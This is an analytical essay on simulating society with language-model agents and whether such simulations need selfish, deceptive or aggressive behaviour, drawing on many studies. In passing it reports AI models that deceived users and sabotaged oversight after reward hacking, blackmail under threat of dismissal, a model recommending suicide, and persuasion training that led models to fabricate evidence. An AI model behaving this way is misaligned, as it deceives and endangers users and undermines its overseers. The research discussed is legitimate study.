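The slogan is right that models can reproduce the worst of human behaviour. They learn many bad characters from human text, and determined people can bring these out. Vetter and colleagues made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned by strengthening a single feature in the model. That is nearly twice the rate that harmful fine-tuning had achieved, and no ordinary group of people talks that way.

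The slogan is mostly wrong about default behaviour, because post-training can move the default a long way from the human average in either direction. The chat models' unusual altruism is one example. A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI had trained for internal use to answer every request, is an example in the other direction. Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the 44 test prompts were misaligned. In about half of those, the model responded to a harmless question about a personal problem by recommending suicide and giving instructions. Very few humans would reply like that, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to the way they had trained the model to comply, not to its human data.

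Training can change a model in ways that its default behaviour doesn't show. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, GPT-4o still scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was already clearly stronger. Models OpenAI trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the 44 prompts, yet in other tests they deceived users more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

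The slogan compares machines with people, so we can't yet check it for behaviour under pressure. To put a 22% rate of blackmail in context, we would need to know how many human office workers would do the same if they faced dismissal and held the same compromising emails.

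## Does an accurate simulation need the bad behaviour?

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first.

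The two crowds have average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. A simulator that made one person slightly more restrained than in real life would predict a broken window when the town is about to have a riot. The total variation distance between the two sets of thresholds is 0.01, far below the 0.15 that Simile accepts.

Granovetter designed that crowd to be fragile, but he found the same sensitivity in more natural ones. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, about one person riots. If the standard deviation is 15, everybody does. The outcome switches at a little over 12. The wider curve has more people with low thresholds, who can start the riot and set off those in the middle. So a simulator can get the average threshold right and still miss the riot because its people are too alike.

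Language models tend to simulate people as too alike. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "average persona" in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. In a game of choosing numbers, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it picked the less popular numbers much less often than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies Wu and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half had checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among people. If the missing variation includes most of the selfish, angry and dishonest behaviour, a simulation of a riot or a bank run is likely to be inaccurate.

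### Chatrooms where nobody quarrels

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, filled chatrooms with simulated people and compared their conversations with human ones. They used eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each participant had a social role, which the model usually invented, and the model wrote everybody's messages in turn.

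The invented people had much better jobs than real people do. The researchers sorted the jobs into the International Labour Organization's (ILO) standard categories and compared them with the ILO's estimates for the world's workers. They also counted how often job titles from each category appear in Google's collection of digitised books, which they used as a stand-in for the models' training text.

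| Occupation | World's workers | Roles the models invented | Mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

The roles the models invented resemble those in the books far more than those in the world. Part of the gap may come from the comparison, since the world figure includes many farmers who would be unlikely to join an English-language chatroom. But cleaners and labourers do use chatrooms, and the models hardly ever invented either.

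The conversations were also too cheerful. Bian and colleagues scored every message with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. Messages from all eight models were more positive than human messages, except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ significantly from one of the two human collections. The simulated people also used fewer words of disagreement and negation, and kept returning to whatever topic came up first. If somebody mentioned a park, the others would keep talking about picnics there. The researchers also tested one small model in chatrooms of up to 32 participants, and the tone became steadily more positive as the number rose above five.

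They traced the cheerfulness and the skewed mix of jobs to different sources. Developers often use collections of rated answers in post-training, and in two well-known ones, PRISM and UltraFeedback, the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones. So the farm workers seem to be missing because of the records, and the quarrels seem to be missing at least partly because of what raters reward. The evidence about raters is only a correlation, because nobody retrained a model on preferences for less positive answers to see whether its chatrooms changed. A modeller can correct the mix of jobs by drawing them from a census, but this will not make the simulated people argue.

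The human conversations in this study came from crowdworkers paid to chat with a stranger about a set topic or an assigned character. That is about as civil as online conversation gets, so the gap between the models and a football forum is probably larger. On the other hand, the simulated people had nothing to fight over, so we can't tell from this study how they would behave if a shop had only ten packets of pasta left. Bian and colleagues warn that a simulation of panic buying might show everybody calmly discussing the situation.

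### Asking a model to play the villain

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model will drop its default politeness when the prompt asks it to play an unpleasant person. The study used 800 characters from fiction, with 200 in each of four moral groups: paragons, such as Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*; people who are flawed but good; egoists, who put their own interests first without being malicious; and villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon. The researchers told the model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked it to continue the story.

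Another language model then compared the result with the character's listed traits. It rated the severity of each inconsistency from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

score = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the severity ratings, M is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates longer dialogues for having more room for error.

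Averaged over all models, moral paragons scored 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, with villains scoring only slightly lower. This is a problem for social simulation, which needs egoists far more often than villains. A bank run, for example, can happen when enough people want to get their own money out first, even if none of them is cruel.

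The models can write open aggression, but they have trouble with a character who is pleasant on the surface while planning to cheat someone. Across the villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew some of the heaviest penalties. In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan an arrogant fool and he threatened to send her home in pieces. GLM-4.6, the Chinese model with the highest villain score (2.96), wrote a tense conversation in which each probed the other for weakness.

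Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayals of villains. Their best evidence is that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top for general conversation but 16th of 18 at playing villains. However, they tested only chat models, so they can't rule out that deceit is simply harder to write than kindness. The characters are also fictional, and a model that plays a fictional villain badly might still simulate a tax evader adequately. Finally, the scoring formula adds 0.6 points for four extra turns, about as much as the whole gap between paragons and villains, so differences in dialogue length could produce some of the effect.

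The rating model may itself be biased towards nice characters. In *HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three human experts and a language model judged the same 100 simulated scenes. On a general scale for how human the characters seemed, the experts' scores averaged 84.6 out of 100 and the model's averaged 53.8. On fidelity to the character, the averages were 83.1 and 65.4. The model marked down realistic but unattractive behaviour. For a lack of empathy, it gave 5 out of 100 to a character who defensively blamed outsiders for a failure, although the character was supposed to blame outsiders. When the researchers replaced the general scales with checklists of specific behaviours, the model's scores came close to the experts'.

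Yi and colleagues took their rating method from the same earlier project that supplied these general scales, so some of their gap may come from the rater. But the rater probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the scene with Maeve and Erawan it took points off when the characters were not devious enough. Maeve gave away valuable information, and Erawan lost his composure.

*HumanLLM* also contains some evidence that ordinary training data hinders realistic simulation. Further training of a small open model on general problem-solving and conventional role-play halved its score for expressing psychological patterns, from 18.6% to 9.1%. Adding conversations written around 244 such patterns, including biases and unpleasant traits, raised the score to 25.7%. The researchers designed both the added conversations and the test, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. They also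 acknowledge a tension between safety and fidelity, because a model that convincingly acts hostile or manipulative for a researcher may do the same to a customer. They recommend further safety training before anyone uses such a model outside research, but this could remove the behaviour they had added.

### How far the models are from real groups

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely 45 models match real populations. It used 20 datasets of human answers to moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and opinion surveys, from more than 130 countries. Each model was given a description of a group of people and predicted what share of the group would choose each answer, which was then compared with the real share.

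Their measure is again total variation distance, which amounts to the fraction of people who would have to change their answer for the prediction to be right. To turn the distance into a score, Hu and colleagues compare it with the result of a blind guess that gives every answer an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) ÷ TVD(people, equal shares))

Suppose that 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives and 20% would do nothing. A blind guess of 50% each is off by 0.30. A model that predicts 62% would divert it is off by 0.18, and scores 40. A perfect prediction scores 100, a blind guess scores 0, and a prediction worse than a blind guess scores below 0. In practice, the researchers divide by the blind guess's average distance across the whole dataset, because dividing by its distance on a single question would mean dividing by zero when people are evenly split.

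The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, about as good as the prediction of 62% in the example. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Current models may well do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, but this was a poor result for a technology that companies were already selling as a substitute for surveys.

Models did best on opinions and self-descriptions, and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a blind guess on tests of Machiavellianism (a manipulative and cynical attitude to others) and belief in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suggest that training for good behaviour suppresses these views. That is plausible, but the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has little to do with good behaviour. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9 on a test of authoritarian attitudes, so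 a commercial assistant can sometimes represent disagreeable opinions well.

### Why post-training helps on some questions and hurts on others

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions sorted by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly divided. Where people nearly all agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On questions more divided than that, the base models simulated people better.

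They explain this by what each stage of training penalises. Pre-training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model:

D(data‖model) = Σ data × ln(data ÷ model)

Post-training with rewards minimises a divergence in the opposite direction to pre-training, from the model to a target that favours highly rated answers. The direction matters a great deal for rare behaviour. If a model never produces abuse in reply to the comment whose replies are 3% abusive, but otherwise matches the data, the pre-training penalty is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to replies that occur in the data. In the opposite direction, the penalty against the same data is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, because the formula only counts replies the model produces. The post-training target also usually contains less abuse than the data, since raters don't like it. A model can therefore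 drop a minority's behaviour with almost no penalty.

Even so, among models with more than about 10 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher overall, apparently because they are better at following a description of whom to simulate. Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning directly adds 6.5 points on average, but takes away 1.7 by narrowing the spread of answers. Centaur, the Llama model with further training on psychology experiments, kept more of the spread but scored 8.5, against 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. Nobody seems to have built a model yet that combines the base models' wider spread of answers with the instruction-tuned models' ability to follow descriptions.

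The benchmark may overstate how well the instruction-tuned models can stand in for a crowd. Hu and colleagues asked them to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, because this worked much better than using the models' probabilities of choosing each answer. But in a simulation, each resident makes a choice, and the crowd's behaviour is the sum of those choices. A model may be able to report that 20% of people would refuse to help a stranger and still, when it plays a hundred people one at a time, have nearly all of them help.

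### Do bigger models simulate people better?

Park told Sequoia Capital that progress in simulating people had more or less levelled off, but Hu and colleagues found that fidelity rises with model size in every model family they could compare. These claims concern different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Hu and colleagues measured how well smaller and larger models from the same family predict a group's answers. The scores rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so going from 7 billion to 70 billion improves the score about as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion. Park's 1,052-person study looked at predictions about individuals across generations of models, and a much newer model barely helped. A larger model may have learned more about Americans in general, which helps it predict how many of them support a policy, but it hasn't learned more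 about the particular person being interviewed.

SimBench provides some support for Park's further point that better problem-solving doesn't make a model better at imitating people. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at greater length lowered its score slightly, from 40.80 to 39.46. Across eight models, simulation scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge but only 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. Much of the recent progress in AI has been in mathematics and programming, so it would not be surprising if simulated people had improved more slowly.

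Model size helps even less with simulating how a person's state varies from day to day. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, created 300 imaginary employees, had each model rate their engagement, creativity and trust in their team over six working days, and compared the results with published findings about real employees. The models usually got the direction of known relationships right, for example that more conscientious people are more engaged. But how realistic the daily variation was had little to do with model size. The most accurate on this measure was Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model that came within about 4% of the human figure and narrowly beat the frontier model that was best at mathematics.

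For the riot, this kind of variation matters at least as much as average opinion. People's thresholds presumably change with their mood, so someone who wouldn't normally throw a stone might do so on a bad day.

### Trouble without troublemakers

Some social problems arise without bad people. In Schelling's model, neighbourhoods divide even though no resident demands complete segregation. Wu and colleagues cite a version using language models that also produced segregation, even though the agents were fairly similar and had simple instructions.

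Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found something similar in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They built a bare social network on which simulated users could post, repost and follow one another. The users had political loyalties, but the researchers didn't make any of them trolls or propagandists. The network still developed partisan echo chambers, a small elite who received most of the attention, and a bias towards the most polarised voices. The researchers then tried six remedies, including a feed in chronological order. The improvements were modest, and some remedies eased one problem but worsened another. The researchers suspect the cause is a feedback loop in which emotional reactions determine what people share, sharing determines whom they follow, and following determines what they see next.

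If this is right, a simulator of fairly nice people can be good enough for an important class of problems, and may even be more informative for them than a realistic one. When polite agents produce an echo chamber, the modeller learns that removing rude users from the platform would probably not be enough to prevent it. But if polite agents don't riot, drain a bank or defraud each other, that is very weak evidence that people wouldn't.

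An accurate simulation seems to need the bad behaviour when the outcome depends on what a few people do rather than on what most people do. Segregation and echo chambers come from many small choices that lean the same way, so a model of the average person can reproduce them. That model would miss the person who starts a riot and the few who commit fraud. If nobody in a simulated welfare scheme lies on the application form, the scheme will look more affordable than it would be in practice.

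The model itself may have produced some of the polarisation in the social-media result. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which strong prompts for distinct roles turned agents into exaggerated or toxic caricatures. A model trained on thousands of articles about angry partisans may write partisans who are angrier than real ones. So simulated people can be too nice in one setting and too nasty in another, and the modeller needs human data to find out which.

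### Realistic agents and valid models

Even if somebody solved all of this and built agents that lie, panic and insult each other exactly as often as people do, some modellers would object that realistic agents don't by themselves make a model valid.

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, make the case with a thought experiment about how a new product spreads. The standard account is the Bass model, which has only two parameters. If F is the fraction of people who already own the product, the fraction who buy it in the next period is

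f = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the influence of advertising and q the influence of other people. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, about 1% of people buy the product in the first year, and 4.25% a year when half of them own it. Anyone can see what drives the curve and change p or q to see what happens.

A modeller could replace this with 100 talking agents, among them Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. One step in the Bass model is often a year, so either a single conversation has to stand for a year of the agents' lives, or the modeller has to simulate a year of conversation. Without instructions, the agents may talk about the weather instead of the product. If the modeller tells them to discuss the product and decide within ten rounds, the modeller has begun to script the result. If the modeller tells them to count how many neighbours have bought one, the agents are just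 following the old rule, and the conversation adds nothing. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are too wordy to explain anything and too artificial to be a faithful record of how people behave.

This objection is strong when language-model agents are used to explain behaviour, but weaker when the wording itself matters. For example, nobody can write a two-parameter equation for how people will react to a particular vaccination leaflet. Zeng and colleagues accept this, and recommend language models for situations where meaning and nuance are central.

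Their argument also helps to separate bad behaviour from bad language. Granovetter's model gives rioters no personality or speech. It represents each one by a single number, their threshold for joining in, yet it explains why two nearly identical crowds can behave so differently. Someone simulating a riot needs the right thresholds, and making agents swear like real rioters doesn't help if they join in at the wrong moment.

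Taillandier and colleagues ask how errors in individual agents affect the simulated society. Sometimes the errors add up, so that twice as many mistaken agents make the total twice as wrong. Sometimes interactions amplify them, as in the riot, where one person's slightly higher threshold keeps 99 people from rioting. The agents can also drift together towards the model's default behaviour, which is the hardest case to notice because the simulation looks stable.

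Taillandier and colleagues propose a useful check, which they have not yet tried. Researchers would record how often the agents make each choice, then rerun the simulation with the language models replaced by simple agents that make those choices at the same rates, regardless of what other agents say. If the society turns out the same, the conversations contributed nothing to the result. For now, they consider language-model agents well suited to training games and defensible for exploring hypotheses, but consider their use for precise predictions, such as election results, unsupported.

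A simulation can get the totals right and still be wrong about how they arise, because different mechanisms can produce the same result. Modellers call this equifinality. For example, if 3% of the messages on a forum are abusive, it could be that 3% of users are always abusive, or that every user is abusive in 3% of their messages. A simulator could match the overall rate of abuse with either population. But if the operator banned the most abusive 3% of users, the abuse would stop in the first case and hardly change in the second.

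## Does encoding bad behaviour defeat the aim of improving society?

A simulator whose people lie, panic and bear grudges as often as real people do would be better for testing a benefit scheme and for finding out which lies people believe. Critics also worry that a model of past behaviour may help to keep that behaviour going, that records made under old rules may be a poor guide to life under new ones, and that simulated victims might suffer. These objections don't show that a model must leave out bad behaviour to help reduce it, but they do bear on who should run such a simulator and how far anyone should trust it.

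### Practising on a simulated public

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated people. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They always instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

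After training on 1,024 items for each job, each model competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception. In sales, it looked for unfair or deceptive practices, and in elections and social media, for figures that weren't in the source. With text feedback, the results were:

| Job | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
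|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model became both more popular and more deceptive, although Qwen's sales hardly improved. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular but contained fewer invented figures. The abstract gives more dramatic numbers, but for sales and elections it pairs the gain from one training run with the deception from another. For example, it reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the run that produced that gain.

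The percentages also make small changes sound large. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand. Qwen's 189% rise in social media disinformation is more serious, at about 31 more posts in a thousand, but some of the invented details were minor. For example, one post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78.

The simulated public was also odd, and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced these biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%, and populist language in campaign statements by 19%. But invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

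The researchers also showed 38 people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, one from before training and one from after. Across 925 choices, participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This should worry anyone who builds simulators, because it suggests that a model can practise on simulated customers and get better at persuading real ones. The result doesn't show that deception made the pitches more persuasive. GPT-4o flagged only 0.3 percentage points more of the pitches after training, far too few to explain a six-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal, most of what Llama learned was ordinary salesmanship.

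### Prosecutors who invent evidence

A setting with a stronger reward for persuasion produced much more dishonesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models prosecute cases from the 1674–1913 trial records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so anything the prosecutor made up was easy to identify. A second model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability.

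Before training, the smaller prosecutor could raise a stubborn juror's probability by 49 points from 10%. After training, the increase was 86 points, but the prosecutor also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one. Misrepresentation, invention and logical argument were all among the tactics most strongly associated with winning the juror over, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

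The best reply to the worry about exploitation is that researchers can change the reward without changing the simulated public. Wei and colleagues showed the models examples of honest persuasion, then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic a model used. The number of such tactics per case fell by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one. Persuasion still improved, by 31% and 49% respectively, but less than it had without the penalty, when it improved by about 76% in the smaller model and more than doubled in the larger one. All the jurors were simulated, and real jurors might have reacted differently to the models' fabrications.

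Removing bad behaviour from the simulated public would not have prevented any of this. GPT-4o-mini is a polite assistant, and it worked well as a practice audience. A manipulator needs simulated people who believe lies, even if they never tell any. A cleaned-up public may even be easier to fool than the real one. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

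Still, the reply depends on somebody wanting to include the penalty, and a company that earns more by misleading its customers has little reason to. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the source of Wei and colleagues' court cases, aimed to simulate human decisions better, and warned that related techniques could help someone manipulate vulnerable people whose weaknesses they know. Existing safeguards are patchy. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election material but accepted the sales and social media jobs.

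### When a description becomes a norm

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares AI systems to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have already said and done. She worries that people will mistake this reflection of their past for a guide to what they can become.

A record can perpetuate itself. Suppose shoplifting is equally common in two districts, but the police patrol one of them twice as heavily and so make twice as many arrests there. If the city assigns each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's arrests, it will keep recording twice as many arrests in that district every year. The difference between the districts comes entirely from the policing, even though the data seem to describe shoplifters.

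In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a similar problem for language, which they called value lock. Social movements often try to change how people talk about a subject. A model trained on older text keeps producing the older language, and the people who rely on the model keep reading and repeating it. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues describe other ways machines influence people. Recommendation systems influence whom people learn from, and chatbots pass on knowledge and may amplify the biases in it.

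Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this worry mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In the model, a group of people estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, each person makes a new, imprecise measurement and consults an AI adviser that learns from everyone's current opinions. People treat the adviser as an independent source, so when it repeats their own opinion, they count it as new evidence.

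Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. With n people, each round trip through the machine multiplies the confidence they have borrowed from each other by

n × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and everybody eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, the echoes of early errors grow faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, two weights of just over 0.1 are enough for this to happen.

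Such easy lock-in assumes that the AI grows more confident with every extra person it learns from. If the AI instead gave each of the 100 people a hundredth of the weight, the number would equal λ₂, and beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 people played by GPT-4.1 Nano repeatedly consulted an adviser that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, which included falling populations and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because copies of a single model tend to converge anyway.

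The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations with ChatGPT models, from a collection covering 167,062 users, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. If new versions of a model absorb users' opinions and feed them back, variety should start falling faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. But over the whole year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary, and it covers only what people type into a chatbot, which may change while their beliefs stay the same.

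Feedback from machines can also improve what people do. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of Go, where the quality of professional players' moves barely improved between 1950 and 2016 but rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players adopted some of the program's strategies and developed moves that differed from both its own and those of earlier players. However, AlphaGo had practised against itself and learned from who won. Societies have no score that everyone accepts, so a simulator of society cannot correct what it learns from human records in the same way.

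A better reply to Vallor's worry is that describing people differs from advising them or deciding about them. If a housing department's simulation shows landlords turning away applicants with foreign names, officials can treat this as a problem to solve. The same pattern does harm in software that selects tenants, because the software itself turns those applicants away. The danger with a simulator is that officials stop noticing this difference and might, for instance, advise applicants to avoid districts where the simulation predicts they will be refused.

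### Old records and new rules

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models governments used to forecast the effects of their policies. Economists had fitted these models to past data, in which high inflation tended to go with low unemployment. Some concluded that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But people's decisions depend on the policies they expect. Once firms and workers expect higher inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the extra jobs disappear. A pattern in the records can therefore break down when a government tries to use it.

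This is awkward for anyone who hopes to improve society by simulating untried policies. Imagine a country with a 25% income tax that is considering a rate of 70%. An economist might predict how much income people will declare with the formula

declared income = present income × ((1 − t) ÷ 0.75)ᵉ

Here t is the new tax rate, 1 − t is the share of income that people keep (0.75 at the present rate), and e measures how strongly they respond to a change in that share. Past changes of one or two percentage points had little effect on the income people declared, so suppose the records give e a value of 0.2. The formula then predicts that the new rate will raise 58 for every 100 of present income, more than double the current 25.

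But in the past, few people hid income, because at a rate of 25% they saved too little to justify an accountant's fee and the risk of getting caught. At 70%, they save nearly three times as much. If this raises e to 1.5, the tax brings in less than 18, and the government loses money. The records show little tax evasion because the old rules gave people little reason to evade, not because anyone removed it from the data. A simulator could therefore match the records perfectly and still miss the bad behaviour that determines the outcome.

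Language models offer a partial solution. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) acknowledges that statistical models extrapolate poorly to new policies, and proposes simulating individual decisions with language models instead. A simulated taxpayer told about the 70% rate might consider hiring an accountant, because the model was trained on text about people in other countries who did so.

*LLM Economist* (2025) uses simulated workers to test tax policies. It assumes that the best tax rate shifts, because people's responsiveness changes with the rate, and it has the simulated citizens vote periodically on who sets the taxes. The paper claims that these votes soften Lucas's criticism, since the rules can then change along with the economy. I think this addresses a different problem. Lucas doubted that forecasters knew how people would respond to new rules, and adding elections to a simulation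 doesn't make its people respond more realistically.

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) provides better evidence that simulated people can cope with unfamiliar rules. Its example is a game in which one player decides how to share $20 with another. If most people offer between $6 and $9, a model told to pick a random number in that range will match them well, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. A model told that it is self-interested but fair might handle both games. Manning and Horton therefore base their instructions on a theory of why people act, tune them on data from one experiment, and check them on a different one before using them to predict anything new.

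To test this, they designed 883,320 variations on a game in which players try to outguess each other. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. On average, their agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as the same model did without special instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theory prediction. Almost none of these games could have been in the model's training data.

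The result weakens Lucas's objection but doesn't remove it. Manning and Horton say that their statistical guarantee covers only the family of games they sampled from. They also measured how people first play a game, whereas taxpayers have years to learn about loopholes from accountants and each other. *Bias Cascade* (2026) points out that simulated people can hold the right beliefs about a new situation and still act differently from real people. Before adopting the 70% rate, the government would learn more from trying a smaller increase in one region and measuring how much declared income falls.

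### Could simulated people suffer?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). A sufficiently detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious, and a machine might create and destroy vast numbers of such minds to learn about psychology and society. He called this mind crime. The objection applies only if simulated people can have experiences. If they can, running a simulation a hundred times to see how often a massacre happens would be a terrible act, however useful the results. Writing what a person in pain would say doesn't require feeling pain, and nobody has shown that today's language-model agents feel anything, though nobody has ruled it out. A simulation that copied the workings of a brain would make this concern much more serious. Modellers can often study violence without simulating minds, as Granovetter did in his model of riots.

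### Rehearsing harm to prevent it

A simulation of society has to include bad behaviour, because nobody can test a safeguard against a harm that the simulation leaves out. An epidemic model has to include infection for the same reason.

Suppose a city orders people with a dangerous infection to stay at home. Those who obey infect 0.5 other people on average, and those who ignore the order infect 3. If 90% obey, the overall average is 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. If only 75% obey, the average is 1.125, and the outbreak grows. The order works only if more than 80% of people follow it. A simulation in which everybody is considerate would give an average of 0.5 and make the order look sufficient. One that includes people who break the rules, and their reasons for doing so, could help the city compare fines with sick pay as ways to get more people to obey.

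*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) applies this idea to bank runs, one of the disasters Park hopes to study, using language models to play the depositors. Because its model has no special training on human choices, the paper sensibly treats the depositors' behaviour as a cautious starting assumption that needs checking against data, and recommends testing how much the results depend on that assumption.

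Whether such a simulation does good depends largely on who runs it. A bank regulator could use it to find the announcement that best calms depositors, while a speculator betting against the bank could use it to find the rumour that makes them withdraw their money fastest. Removing panic from the simulation would make it useless to both, but the regulator would lose more, because an unscrupulous speculator can test rumours on the real public, whereas a regulator can't start a real bank run to learn how to stop one. That is a good reason to build the simulation, though the risk of misuse is also a good reason to restrict access to it.

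Even a well-meaning operator can go wrong by optimising for the wrong thing. If a health department tests a thousand vaccination leaflets on simulated readers and picks the most persuasive, that leaflet may well frighten or mislead people, as the Old Bailey prosecutors misled their jurors. Scoring leaflets for honesty too would help. The department would also tend to pick a leaflet whose score is too high, because some of the thousand will score well only through the simulator's errors.

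So the results need checking on real people, which Wu and colleagues describe as a major open question for these simulations. A check has to measure the harm as well as the benefit. El and Zou asked their human participants which description would make them more likely to buy a product, but not what they believed about the product afterwards. A trial of the vaccination leaflet should record how many readers get vaccinated and how many end up believing something false. No such trial is possible for a bank run, so a regulator would do better to choose safeguards that still work if real depositors panic sooner than the simulated ones.

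## Can a system know bad behaviour without acting on it?

A crime novelist can work out how a poisoner would get arsenic without poisoning anyone. It is less obvious that a language model can know about bad behaviour without acting on it, because it uses the same calculation to predict what a poisoner would write and to write it.

A model represents a behaviour if it can recognise the behaviour, predict when people will do it, or portray it on request. A model is disposed to a behaviour if it would produce that behaviour without being asked, in the situations where people use the model. A disposition can stay hidden. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and an assistant that would blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown has that disposition even if nobody threatens to shut it down.

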